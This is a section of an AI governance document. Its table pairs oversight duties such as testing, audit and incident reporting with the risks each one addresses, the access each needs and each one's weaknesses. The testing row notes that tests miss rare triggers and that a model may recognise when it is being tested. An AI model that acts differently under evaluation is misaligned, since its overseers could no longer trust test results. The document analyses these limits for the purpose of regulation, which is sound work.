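### Matching duties to risks

The table sets out what each duty can address. The access column shows what the person checking compliance needs.

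| Duty | Risk it addresses | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Unsuitable training data, undisclosed limits, careless development | Outside-the-box | The developer cannot record faults it never looked for |
| Testing | Common errors, weak safeguards, dangerous abilities | Black-box for the public service; a version without filters, or permission to fine-tune, for underlying abilities | Tests miss rare triggers, and the provider or model may recognise them |
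| Change notice | Silent updates, model substitution, sudden withdrawal | Version records, plus black-box access for repeat tests | The provider may not know of a fault, or may lie about the version |
| Incident reporting | Break-ins, stolen weights, serious misuse | The developer's logs | Deadlines usually start at discovery, so a company that does not look has nothing to report |
| Audit | False or selective claims by the developer | Outside-the-box, with grey-box or white-box access for some hidden flaws | Auditors may depend on the developer for access and future work |
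| Liability | Harm that the developer or seller could have prevented | Relevant records, by court order if necessary | It comes after the harm and needs a victim who can identify the cause |
| Exclusion from critical uses | Hidden flaws where a failure could cost lives or livelihoods | No access to the model, but records of which model each product contains | Users lose the benefits and may switch to an equally opaque model |
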